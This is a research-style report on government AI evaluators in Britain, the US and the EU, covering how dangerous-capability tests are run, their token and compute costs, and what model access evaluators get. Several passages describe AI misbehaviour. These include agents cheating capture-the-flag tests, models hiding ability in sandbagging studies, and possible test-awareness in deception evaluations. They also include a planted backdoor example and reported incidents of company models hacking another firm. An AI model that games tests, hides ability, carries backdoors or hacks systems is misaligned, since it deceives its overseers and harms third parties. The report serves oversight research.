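# Compute, staff, access and procurement limits on government AI evaluators

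## What government AI evaluators do and what makes a test credible

A government AI evaluator is a public body that tests AI models itself instead of relying on what companies report about them. These bodies mainly test frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, for abilities that could do serious harm, such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone make a biological or chemical weapon. Britain set up its evaluator in November 2023, and ten other countries, including France and Japan, have since set up similar organizations (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*). The British, American and European bodies do similar work under very different legal arrangements.

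### The bodies and their powers

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, tests models before and after their release. On its website, AISI describes itself as a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, although the government page for the AI minister's speech, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026), already names a new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. AISI has no legal power to make a company hand over a model and, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out, depends on developers' goodwill.

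The American counterpart has had three names. The Biden administration created it as the US AI Safety Institute, modeled on the British institute (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026). In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (NIST, 2025). It is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI. Because the organization is the same one throughout, this report calls it CAISSI in all three periods.

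CAISSI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. According to NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, its remit is to sign voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of national security risks. In May 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Edwards (2026) reported in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* that these also allow tests in classified settings and let experts from other agencies take part. By then CAISSI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models.

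On June 2, 2026, the White House gave three more US agencies a testing role through the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order directs the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to build a classified process for measuring the cyber abilities of AI models. NIST has only a consulting role. Companies take part voluntarily, and the order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorizes a mandatory license for releasing one.

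Only the European Union's evaluator can compel companies to give it access. The AI Office, which the European Commission set up within itself by a decision of January 2024, supervises general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act. Under Article 92, it can evaluate these models and request access to do so, and companies that refuse can be fined. These powers took effect on August 2, 2026. The Commission puts the maximum fine at 3% of a company's global annual turnover, and it can also order a model off the market. It says it prefers technical dialogue with companies, and it holds the formal powers in reserve for cases where dialogue fails.

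### One evaluation from start to finish

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a new, unreleased model could break into a company's network without human help.

The evaluator first needs access to the model. A trained model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, and anyone who holds them can run, alter or steal the model. Most leading American developers keep the weights on their own servers, so the evaluator usually sends requests there over a connection the company controls. Open-weight models are easier to get because anyone can download them. NIST says CAISSI evaluated the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 without needing a place in the developer's release schedule. For a closed model, the evaluator also wants a version with reduced safeguards. If a model refuses to attack a network, the evaluator learns that the safeguard works on that request, but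 not whether the model could have carried out the attack. Edwards reported that developers frequently supply such versions to CAISSI.

The risk being tested determines what kind of evidence a test can produce. CAISSI's remit includes cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The AI Security Institute also studies what specialists call loss of control, meaning whether a model can carry out AI research by itself, copy itself, manipulate people or otherwise evade attempts to control it. For cybersecurity, the evaluator can let the model attempt a real attack on a sealed-off copy of a network. Evaluators cannot responsibly run an equivalent test with a pathogen, so for biological risk they use exam-like questions and planning exercises, or they run an uplift study, which compares how well people do a task with and without the model's help. Methods for uplift studies are still unsettled,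 and NIST's draft guide, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), went out for public comment only in late November.

Next, engineers build the tasks. For the network test, they create an imitation company network, plant realistic flaws in it and hide a secret string of characters on the last machine, so that finding the string is clear proof of success. The tasks should be new, because if a test and its solutions are on the internet, the model may have read them in training, and a high score then measures memory. To address this problem in selected areas, NIST's AI Technology Evaluation grades models on exclusive data, according to *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026).

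A language model on its own can only take in text and produce more text. It processes text in tokens, which are often words or parts of words, and providers measure and charge for its use by the token. To act on a network, the model needs a scaffold, which is software that passes its output to tools such as a command line, feeds the results back, and keeps notes when the record grows too long for the model to process at once. The model and its scaffold together are called an agent. Elicitation means finding the prompts, tools and settings under which the agent shows its full ability. An engineer watches the agent fail, works out whether the model or the scaffold was at fault, changes something and tries again.

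The evaluator then runs the agent on the tasks many times. Each run has a token budget, the most tokens the agent may use before the software stops it. These runs carry some danger because the agent has attack tools and weakened safeguards. In October 2026, NIST, CISA and the NSA published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents during the training and evaluation of agents. A normal government test fits the scope of these practices, which *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* (gHale, 2026) describes as long tasks with little human supervision, especially where the model is unreleased or has reduced safeguards.

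The network test is easy to grade because the agent either found the string or did not. Free-text answers about laboratory work need expert graders, or a second model whose marks experts have checked. In both cases somebody should also read the transcripts, the step-by-step records of what the agent did, because a score can be wrong in either direction. An agent may find the string in a file that an engineer left exposed by mistake, which counts as a success but shows no skill at hacking. Cheating of this sort is common enough that CAISI's staff have written a post about it on their NIST research blog. An agent can also fail because a tool crashed at the second step.

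The evaluator's last step is to report its findings to officials and to the developer, who can still fix problems. According to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, AISI's pre-release tests have identified dozens of vulnerabilities. The public may or may not see the findings. CAISSI has stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

### Five conditions of a credible test

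The minister or regulator who receives such a report can't redo the work, so they need good reason to rely on it. A test is credible if the evaluator is independent of the developer, has done enough elicitation that a failure means the model can't do the task, has repeated the runs often enough for the result to be reliable, has covered the serious risks, and has finished in time to affect a decision.

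Independence means that the evaluator picks the tasks, runs them and writes the conclusions without needing the developer's approval. The most explicit rules are in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which governs outside experts the Commission may appoint to test on its behalf. Before appointing an expert, the Commission must consider whether the expert shares owners, managers, personnel or resources with any AI provider, and whether the two have had a contract in at least the previous 12 months. The Commission may also require the provider to switch off logging so that the company can't see which questions the testers ask. AISI and CAISSI are in a weaker position because a developer that dislikes a report can decline to take part next time. This gives them a reason to be lenient, but it isn't evidence that either has softened a finding.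 Independence requires money above all, because an evaluator that borrows a developer's engineers or uses its computers for free becomes less independent.

Elicitation matters because a model that fails a test may still be able to do the task. One genuine success proves that the model can do it, but a failure shows only that the model failed with the scaffold, prompts and token budget used. A criminal with a better scaffold might get further. Evaluators can read a failure as inability only after a serious effort to make the model succeed. That effort requires tokens, time from engineers who know how to build agents, and access that lets them change the model's settings and get past its refusals.

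Evaluators need to repeat each test because a model given the same task twice will usually act differently the second time, and a real attacker who can easily retry needs only one success. If the model succeeds with probability *p* on each independent attempt, the chance that it fails all of *n* attempts is (1 − *p*)^*n*. For a model that succeeds one time in ten, five attempts will all fail 59% of the time, leading the evaluator to report wrongly that the model can't do the task. With 30 attempts, the chance of that mistake falls to about 4%.

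Repeating a test does not reduce every kind of uncertainty, though. NIST's statistical guidance, as Executive Gov summarized it, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on a fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, which is performance across the wider population of similar questions. If a model always solves ten of 20 tasks and never solves the other ten, its benchmark accuracy is 50%, and more runs will not change that. As an estimate of performance on similar tasks, that figure still has a standard error of √(0.25/20), or about 11 percentage points, if the 20 are a random sample. Halving that error takes 80 tasks, which requires people's time to write more tasks, not just compute for more runs.

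Extra computing power does less to widen a test's coverage. A clean result on hacking gives no information about pathogens, and each field needs its own specialists, some of whom must have access to classified material to recognize a dangerous answer. AISI's program includes loss of control. CAISI's remit refers to "demonstrable risks" and gives cyber, biological and chemical examples, and the classified process that the White House ordered in June covers only cyber abilities. An American test could therefore be excellent within its remit and still not examine whether the model would evade its operators.

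A result also has to arrive while somebody can still act on it, by delaying a release, strengthening a safeguard or warning the people who defend networks. Delay is no longer an option once an open-weight model is released, since nobody can recall the copies. Testing closed models early is a partial substitute. The AI Security Institute found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, matched the cyber performance of closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. If the pattern holds, when a closed model released today has a dangerous cyber ability, defenders have roughly half a year before anyone can download something similar. Timely results require days of access before release, and staff and machines ready when a model arrives. Speed also competes with the other conditions, since better elicitation, more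 repeats and wider coverage all take days from the same short period.

### A failure that is not an inability

A quick benchmark run and a review of the developer's documents take fewer resources than a credible test, but can look like one from outside. The imitation network shows the difference. Suppose, using invented numbers, that reaching the last machine takes twelve steps and the evaluator has set a budget of ten million tokens per run. In each of ten runs, the agent takes eight or nine steps correctly, then reaches its token limit and stops without finding the string.

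An automated benchmark run records this as zero out of ten. That score accurately describes what the model did with ten million tokens, but it doesn't show that the model can't break into the network. Benchmark runs are useful mainly for comparing many models quickly on equal terms. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* recommends considering them where time, expertise or resources are short, but warns that they "cannot meet all AI evaluation objectives."

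A document review starts from the developer's own report, in which it might give the same zero and conclude that the model poses little risk to networks. A careful reviewer would ask how many tokens each run had and demand the transcripts. The AI Office has begun this kind of work, sending its first formal requests for information on August 24, 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. But if the developer never ran the test for longer, no document will show what a longer run would have found. The EU AI Act lets the AI Office evaluate a model itself when the information it has gathered is insufficient to judge whether the company complies.

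An evaluator doing a credible test reads the ten transcripts and sees that the agent was still making progress when the software stopped it. The evaluator raises the budget to 40 million tokens and runs the task again, and the agent finds the string in four runs out of ten, which reverses the finding even though the model is the same. The second test required someone who could recognize an unfinished attack in a long transcript, four times the token budget for each run, and enough days before the release to start over.

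## Compute: what it costs to run the tests

An evaluator that raises its token budget from 10 million to 40 million per run, as in the imitation network, has to pay for the extra tokens. It also pays for the machines that run the network and, if it holds a model's weights itself, for the chips that run the model. These costs grow for different reasons. Token costs have lately become the most awkward, because recent models keep solving new tasks at budgets that evaluators used to consider wasteful.

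### Tokens, chips and test environments

An evaluator that tests a closed model pays the developer by the token. An agent rereads most of its record each time it decides what to do next, so a long run uses far more tokens than the agent writes. Providers cache recent text and charge much less for rereading it. *Putnam 2025 Problems in Rocq using Opus 4.6 and Rocq-MCP* (2026) breaks down one such bill. Agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 wrote computer-checked proofs for problems from a university mathematics competition, using about 1.9 billion tokens at an estimated cost of $1,760. Cached text made up 95% of the tokens, at $0.50 per million. The agents' own output, at $25 per million, made up less than 1% of the tokens but almost a quarter of the cost. The average price was $0.93 per million, so multiplying the token count by the output price would give a bill about 27 times too high.

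An evaluator can run a model on chips it rents or owns if the model is open-weight or its developer lends the weights. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) assumes that an H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, costs $2.50 an hour. At that rate, a server with eight H100s costs $480 a day, whether or not it is in use, and the largest open models may need more than one server. Paying a hosting company by the token avoids paying for idle time. Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) paid this way for the open-weight models in *Beyond Success Rate*, their comparison of security agents. The drawback for a government is that its test questions pass through the hosting company's machines.

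Test environments are cheap when the agent needs only a command line. For one of their software benchmarks, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, gave every run its own isolated container on a shared cluster, which takes engineering effort but little hardware. Testing whether a model can do AI research, a large part of what AISI means by loss of control, costs much more because the agent needs its own chips to train models. MLE-Bench, an OpenAI test built from 75 machine-learning competitions, allows 24 hours on a graphics chip for each competition. A single pass therefore takes 1,800 chip-hours, or about $2,700, excluding tokens. RE-Bench, from the non-profit evaluator METR, gives the agent up to eight hours on as many as six H100s for each of seven research tasks. These costs depend on how long the chips run, so using a cheaper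 model does not reduce them. Tests that touch classified material also need secure clusters, which cost even more.

### What AISI found when it raised the token budget

Until late 2025, evaluators had good reason to keep token budgets small, because agents lost track of what they had done or failed to recover from mistakes, and extra tokens mostly didn't help. In March 2026, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reported that this had changed for models released from November 2025 onward. AISI and Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, each reran some of their private hacking tasks with much larger token limits, up to 50 million per attempt in AISI's case. The newer models could use budgets 10 to 50 times larger than evaluators typically allowed.

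McFadyen and colleagues at AISI described the design in more detail in June. They analyzed results for ten models, released between April 2025 and April 2026, on 71 capture-the-flag tasks, in which the agent must break into a system to find a hidden string. Each model attempted each task five times with a limit of 50 million tokens. The scaffold replaced the older part of a long record with a summary the model wrote. The agent also learned whether each string it submitted was correct, which is fair for this kind of task because a real intruder can usually see whether an attack worked.

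McFadyen and colleagues then measured how fast the success rate was still rising at the token limit. They compared the rate at the full budget with the rate at half of it, and expressed the difference as percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens. They counted anything below one point as a plateau, and none of the ten models had reached one at 50 million tokens. They repeated the measurement on The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, with five models and a limit of 100 million tokens. Three of the five were still improving. The oldest model had leveled off at a low score, apparently the limit of its ability, and the newest, Anthropic's Mythos Preview, had leveled off near the top.

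In July, AISI's *More compute, more capability* extended the cyber analysis to 78 tasks and 11 models, and compared budgets from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens. Models solved around 8% of the tasks only when the budget was at least 10 million tokens. The latest models scored higher still at 100 million and above. AISI also estimated each model's 80% time horizon, which is the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes 80% of the time. For the best models, the horizon was about two hours at 2.5 million tokens and about 14 hours at 50 million.

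The token budget also affected how fast progress appeared to be. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months. In February 2026 its estimate, at 2.5 million tokens per task, was 4.7 months. When AISI re-examined models released over the past year, the trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. A 60% steeper slope shortens the doubling time by three-eighths, which would reduce 4.7 months to about three. A minister who saw only the small-budget figures would have misjudged how capable the models were and how long the government had to prepare.

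The size of these shifts is less certain than their direction. Eight percent of 78 tasks is about six tasks, and these are the longest ones, which most affect an estimate of a 14-hour horizon. AISI also used a single, simple scaffold, so its scores are a lower bound on what a determined team could get from the same models. The newest model in the analysis dates from April 2026, and 50 million tokens are probably not enough to find the limits of the models that followed it in the autumn.

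Larger token budgets raise scores much more on some tests than on others. McFadyen and colleagues ran six models on five tests outside cybersecurity and measured the gain beyond the budget that evaluators usually allow. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, raising the budget from one million to ten million tokens added an average of 11.7 percentage points, though there were only 12 problems and results varied widely between models. The gain was similar on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions in many subjects. On SWE-Bench Pro, a test of software repairs on which 16 million tokens is already normal, nearly doubling the budget added 0.3 points. Scores on HealthBench, which grades answers to medical questions, also rose by 0.3 points, although the budget increased more than 600-fold.

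AISI's explanation is that extra tokens help where the agent can check its own work, by running code or trying out an attack, and do little where it gets no useful feedback. If that is right, exam-like tests of biological knowledge should stay cheap to run, while hacking tests will keep getting more expensive. An evaluator would also have to raise the token budget separately for each test until the score stops rising. If the money runs out first, the score is only a minimum estimate of what the model can do.

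Repeated short runs can't replace long ones. Extra attempts help only if each has a reasonable chance of success, which depends on its token budget. In *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling*, Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues looked at individual tasks instead of averages and found that successful runs on a given task tend to need similar numbers of tokens. Below that range, nearly every attempt fails, however many there are. McFadyen and colleagues split a fixed total of tokens into ten short attempts instead of one long one. On the software tests, splitting improved results only when the total was in the millions, and the newest models generally gained less from it than older ones. On FrontierMath, three of the newer models did worse with ten short attempts than with one long one.

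### Longer tasks need more tokens

The reason long tasks drop out first under a small budget is that agents, like people, need more steps to complete them. AISI took the cheapest successful run on record for each of its 78 cyber tasks and for 211 software tasks from METR, and compared the tokens used with the time a skilled person would need. The relationship is roughly a power law:

tokens needed ∝ (human time)^*b*, with *b* between about 0.7 and 1.0.

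A task that takes a person ten times as long needs ten times as many tokens if *b* is 1.0, and about five times as many if *b* is 0.7. The round figures AISI used to illustrate the relationship imply much steeper growth. They put a one-minute task at thousands of tokens, an hour-long task at millions and a week's work at billions. A thousandfold increase in tokens for a sixtyfold increase in time would need an exponent of about 1.7. The fitted range is the better guide for planning, although AISI had not yet published the full analysis when it reported it.

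AISI estimates that the attack in The Last Ones would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens. If the same exponent holds for longer attacks, one that would take an expert 160 hours, or about a month of work, would need at least 130 million to 240 million tokens per attempt. That is well above AISI's usual limit for single tasks, but a well-funded evaluator could afford it.

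Two other studies suggest caution about using human time to set the token budget for a particular task. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) found a slightly lower exponent, 0.644, for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 on a collection of programming and mathematics puzzles, but it excluded problems that the model solved less than half the time. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) examined 500 software repairs and found only a modest association between experts' difficulty ratings and token use. About 7% of the repairs rated at under 15 minutes used more tokens than the average repair rated at over an hour. These findings are compatible with AISI's, because a trend that is clear between one-minute and 20-hour tasks can easily be hidden by noise between 15 minutes and an hour. An evaluator can use the power law to plan a year's spending, but not to tell whether a particular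 run has had enough tokens.

### What evaluations have cost

Individual runs are affordable. AISI paid an average of about $10 per attempt with the 50-million-token limit, and always less than $60. Irregular's hardest challenges cost close to $100. Total costs are high because a test has many tasks, each task needs repeated runs, and the evaluator has to rerun the whole test for each new model.

The best public cost figures come from academic and industry benchmarks. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a research project that runs agents on standard tests under common conditions, spent about $40,000 on 21,730 runs covering nine models and nine benchmarks. That is less than $2 a run, but each test was run only once. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* puts the cost of running each test eight times at about $320,000. PaperBench, in which an agent tries to reproduce 20 machine-learning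 papers from scratch, costs about $9,500 for one run with OpenAI's o1, now an old model. That includes roughly $1,300 for a second model to grade the work. Running the benchmark eight times costs more than $75,000.

More recent costs vary widely with task length and model. *Beyond Final Scores* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 36 research tasks lasting two to 12 hours, with three runs each. The estimated cost averaged $3.90 per task for the cheapest model, LongCat-2.0, and $89.90 for the strongest, Claude Opus 4.7. These estimates leave out the discount for cached text, so actual bills would be lower. Model use for the whole study, including experiments beyond the 756 main runs, cost about $100,000.

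At the low end of the cost range, Kassianik and colleagues ran 39 hacking challenges three times each and paid between $30 and $95 for most models, capping each attempt at about $2 or less. These figures exclude the cost of the test environments and analysts' time. A low bill can also be misleading. Claude Fable 5 cost only $1.64 because it refused all 117 attempts.

Token prices alone are a poor guide to the cost of a test, because a weaker model may run longer and fail more often. *OpenRUA* (2026), a study of agents that control robots, found that the cost per success ranged from $11.20 to $93.30 across three models. Sonnet 5 had the cheapest tokens but was not the cheapest to use. With higher reasoning effort, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra wrote more at each step but finished sooner, and its average cost per attempt fell from $11.80 to $10.00.

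### A worked example

An evaluator that runs AISI's 78 cyber tasks ten times each would use at most about 2 billion tokens with a limit of 2.5 million per attempt, or 39 billion with a limit of 50 million. The table prices both at $0.93 per million tokens, the average in the Putnam experiment at Claude Opus 4.6's list prices. It then scales up the larger test, assuming that the evaluator covers four areas of risk at the same cost each and tests 20 models a year. Twenty is plausible, given that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026. The last row assumes that engineers use five times as many tokens on trial runs to improve the scaffold and prompts as they do on the final measurement.

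| What the evaluator runs | Maximum tokens | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 78 tasks, 10 attempts, 2.5 million tokens each | 1.95 billion | $1,800 |
| The same with 50 million tokens each | 39 billion | $36,000 |
| Four areas of risk | 156 billion | $145,000 |
| 20 models a year | 3.1 trillion | $2.9 million |
| Trial runs added | 18.7 trillion | $17 million |

The $36,000 for a single test is probably too high for AISI's present tasks, because a run stops as soon as the agent succeeds. The 780 attempts would cost $7,800 at AISI's measured average of $10 per attempt, and $46,800 at its upper bound of $60. Harder tasks push the cost toward the top of that range because more runs fail, and failing runs tend to continue until their tokens run out.

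The yearly totals depend heavily on the assumptions. Assuming four equally expensive areas overstates the cost, because exam-like biology tests need only a small fraction of the tokens. Other assumptions are on the low side. If a model has a one-in-ten chance of completing a task, ten attempts will all fail about 35% of the time, and running 30 attempts would triple the cost. A newer model may cost several times as much per token as Opus 4.6 did. Test suites are also growing. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, published in the fall, used 226 challenges. Ten attempts at each, with 50 million tokens per attempt, would take 113 billion tokens and cost about $105,000 at the same average price.

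Token budgets per attempt are also still rising. *When Agents Slow Down* (September 2026), an academic study, allowed agents 100 million tokens per task and ran five sessions of each, but its compute budget limited it to 14 tasks. On MirrorCode, a test from the research group Epoch AI in which agents rebuild existing programs from scratch, one model used up to a billion tokens on a single program. Running one model on twenty tasks of that size, with ten attempts at each, would cost about $186,000.

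A reasonable estimate is therefore a few million dollars a year for tokens, and perhaps $20 million for an ambitious program. *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence* (Cottier, 2025) also estimated that thorough evaluation costs millions of dollars, and that was before the largest recent increases in token budgets. That is far more than most university groups can spend but well within a national government's means. An evaluator also has to hire the engineers needed to make the runs worth doing.

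Time may be a tighter limit than money. To use 39 billion tokens in a two-week window before a release, an evaluator would have to process about 32,000 tokens per second, day and night. Providers limit how fast a customer can send requests. In the Putnam experiment, the agents worked for less than 18 of the 52 hours, and rate limits and the researchers' absences accounted for the rest. A government that can pay for a test could still fail to finish it in time unless the developer raises the limit.

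### Why falling prices don't settle the matter

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) combined token prices from April 2024 to November 2025 with the number of tokens that models used on standard tests. It found that the price of reaching a given score fell by a factor of five to ten each year. Better algorithms accounted for about a factor of three, and cheaper hardware and competition between providers for much of the rest. If an evaluator tested models only for a fixed list of dangerous capabilities, its bill would soon be trivial.

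Over the same period, however, the cost of running the best available models on these tests rose three- to 18-fold each year, because the models were larger and reasoned for longer. The total cost of running a benchmark stayed flat or increased. Evaluators of frontier models pay the cost of running the best models, since their job is to test the newest releases. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models use fewer tokens on the cyber tasks they can solve, which makes old tests cheaper to run. But evaluators also need harder tasks, because a test that every new model passes gives them no new information.

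Costs can rise because models take on longer tasks or because they use more compute for the same work, as Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* points out. The difference matters to a business, which can justify paying more for an agent that finishes a week's work instead of an hour's. It matters much less to an evaluator, which pays for the run either way and has no use for the finished work.

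Falling prices are a good reason to spend more on tests now, an argument Cottier also made in his talk. Suppose a model needs $10,000 worth of tokens to carry out some attack today. Few criminals would pay that for an uncertain result. If the price of a given ability falls five to ten times a year, the same attack will cost $1,000 to $2,000 in a year and $100 to $400 in two. A lecturer in Stanford CS224R (2026), a reinforcement learning course, suggested an even faster fall, with abilities that cost $1 million today perhaps costing $100 next year. An evaluator that pays for expensive runs, rather than testing only at the budgets of today's ordinary users, can find out what many people will soon be able to afford while there is still time to strengthen defenses.

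The argument is weaker for abilities that stay expensive. Gundlach and colleagues measured prices on science questions, competition mathematics and software repairs, not on attacks, and their data end just as AISI began to see agents make good use of very large budgets. Applying the argument to every task would also waste money, because evaluators don't need a million-dollar run to learn that a model can't yet do a task on which it makes no progress.

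### How far cheaper methods help

Evaluators can cut costs by running fewer tasks, stopping runs early, predicting the results of expensive tests from those of cheaper ones, or sharing results. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* reports that, for tests where the model only answers questions, researchers have run fewer tasks and cut computing by a factor of 100 to 200 while still ranking models in nearly the same order. For tests of agents, the best published saving is a factor of 2 to 3.5, and for tests that involve training models, there is no general method for cutting costs.

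Even the smaller saving is of doubtful use to a safety evaluator. The method keeps tasks that were solved in 30% to 70% of past attempts, because these best distinguish between models. It drops the tasks that nearly every model has failed, but a government most needs to know when a new model starts solving those.

Stopping runs early has a similar weakness. In *EarlyEval*, Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained software on records of past runs to predict from an agent's behavior whether it would succeed. They stopped a run once the prediction reached a high enough confidence level. Across three benchmarks, this saved 13% to 26% of the agents' steps and up to 44% of the tokens they read. Between 89% and 97% of the predictions were right. The potential saving is largest on hard tests, because agents fail more often on them and failed runs tend to be longer. In *Beyond Task Success* (2026),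 which covered 27 models and 191 tasks, the typical model took about twice as many rounds when it failed as when it succeeded.

In a capture-the-flag test, though, a run already ends when the agent finds the string, so the software could save compute only by predicting which runs will fail and stopping them early. Software trained on older agents' runs may stop a new agent just before it recovers. It would be most likely to make this mistake on the tasks that AISI's agents solved only after ten million tokens.

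If an evaluator used both methods anyway, the 39 billion tokens in the worked example would fall to about 8 billion to 17 billion, assuming the two savings multiply and token use falls in proportion to the number of steps. That is still roughly four to nine times what the full set of tasks would use at 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

AISI has released a more cautious tool called optstop. AISI says it keeps running a test where the result is uncertain and stops where the estimates are already precise or stable. This shifts compute from easy cases to hard ones without predicting how an unfinished run would end.

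Forecasting could save much more if it worked for new abilities. Jorgensen and colleagues fitted a statistical model to 20 runs cut off at one million tokens and could already tell one generation of AI models from the next. Their full evaluation required five runs on each of 107 tasks at 50 million tokens, or up to about 27 billion tokens. But they also found it hard to predict which new tasks a new model would be able to do. Extending a curve to larger budgets is also risky. METR (2026) notes that success often rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the budget and sometimes follows a power law, but that there may be no consistent relationship. Even if the straight line holds, a model that improves from 5% to 30% as its budget goes from 2 million to 50 million tokens would need 1.25 billion tokens to gain another 25 points.

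A cheap test is best used to decide where to spend on an expensive one. AISI appears to work roughly this way. In July 2026, it compared open-weight and closed models by giving them five attempts at each of 70 tasks, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens. This is enough to show which closed models an open-weight model resembles at that budget. AISI uses very large budgets for the hardest tasks, and it is trying to define a minimum informative budget, the point at which more tokens stop enabling a model to solve new tasks.

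Sharing results would spare evaluators from paying for the same runs twice. A laboratory, a university group, an auditor and a journalist may each test the same model on the same benchmark, and they usually publish only a score, which the others can't build on. The Every Eval Ever project provides a common format for detailed records, and *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* argues that using each expensive result twice would save more than all the compression methods combined. Governments can't publish everything, because full transcripts of a private hacking test would reveal the tasks. But they can exchange records with each other, and AISI says it is sharing its work on token budgets with international partners.

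## Model access: what evaluators are allowed to see, and for how long

Even with enough money for tokens, an evaluator can do little if the developer provides the wrong version of a model, or provides the right one only three days before release. For closed models, the developer usually decides both the version and the timing. The most limited arrangement is black-box access, in which the evaluator sends prompts and reads the answers. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) argues that nobody can audit a model properly this way. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie et al., 2026) tries to specify what evaluators need instead, sorting access by how far they can look into the model, what the company tells them about it and how long they have. Casper is an author of both papers, so the second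 isn't an independent check on the first.

### What each level of access can show

An evaluator using the public interface learns what an ordinary customer can get a model to do with the company's filters in place, but not what the model could do for someone who got past them. For example, Claude Fable 5's 117 refusals in Kassianik and colleagues' tests are not evidence of how well it can hack. Rate limits can also leave an evaluator with too few runs for a reliable result.

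Developers can reduce the safeguards by turning off classifiers, the separate programs that screen prompts and answers, or by supplying a "helpful-only" version that was never trained to refuse harmful requests. Either lets evaluators measure the model's ability more directly, and they can run the same test on the protected version to see how much the safeguards achieve. But evaluators can't tell from answers alone why a model failed or why it behaved well. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found low rates of it in Claude Sonnet 4.5 but was concerned that the model might have recognized that it was being tested. If it had, the low rates could reflect caution during the test rather than honesty.

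To investigate such a case, the evaluator needs the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. This text can show whether the model was stuck, decided to refuse or suspected a test, but it can leave out what actually determined the answer.

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and an evaluator who can see these probabilities doesn't have to estimate them from repeated samples. If a model picks the correct answer to a multiple-choice question about a pathogen 2% of the time, there is about a two-in-three chance that twenty samples will all miss it, but an evaluator with access to the probabilities can see the 2% directly. This method suits short answers, but an attack on a network can succeed through a vast number of different token sequences, so the evaluator still has to run the attack.

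Fine-tuning, which means training the model further on examples the evaluator chooses, can reveal an ability that no prompt brings out. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor and colleagues, 2025), one team trained five models, some of which hid their ability in certain conditions, and another team tried to identify them. Methods that relied on prompts and answers failed when a model convincingly imitated a weaker one. Training on a single correct demonstration consistently restored the full performance of the models that hid their ability. It sometimes improved the honest models too, so a higher score didn't prove that a model had been hiding anything. For a government that mainly wants to know what a model can do, the higher score matters more than whether the model was hiding its ability.

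Full access to the weights, or white-box access, lets an evaluator read and change the model's internal activity while it runs. This helps most with behavior that appears only in circumstances nobody would think to test. For example, someone might plant a backdoor that makes the model write sabotaged code whenever a prompt contains a certain string of eight lowercase letters. There are about 209 billion such strings, so an evaluator trying a million a day would need more than 570 years to test them all, and would probably approve the model without finding the backdoor. With white-box access, the evaluator can also look for traces of the backdoor inside the model, although no method is sure to find one.

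The case for white-box testing comes mostly from experiments on open models. As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator that had tried it on a closed model. A company could allow such testing through what *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (2025) calls "de facto white-box" access, in which the evaluator can run any analysis it likes on the model indirectly but can't copy the weights.

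An evaluator with access to a model's weights would still know little about how the company uses the model. In July 2026, OpenAI confirmed that its models had hacked into another AI company, Hugging Face, and Anthropic later confirmed three similar incidents (Forlini, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, 2026). Apollo Research argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests of the finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because it arose much earlier in development. A clean result on the release version would have been accurate but irrelevant to the incident. To assess that kind of risk, evaluators need to know which internal uses the company monitors and how its staff respond to warnings. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it wants to do the work itself, but its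 argument about timing doesn't depend on that.

Evaluators get part of what they need to know from documents. For METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, an assessment of an Anthropic risk report, Anthropic supplied five passages that it had cut from the public version, a draft of its own internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR had more access for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let it use their most capable internal models and read the raw chains of thought. Model access and documents can't replace each other, because documents can't show that a model has no backdoor and a model's weights don't record whether anyone was monitoring it.

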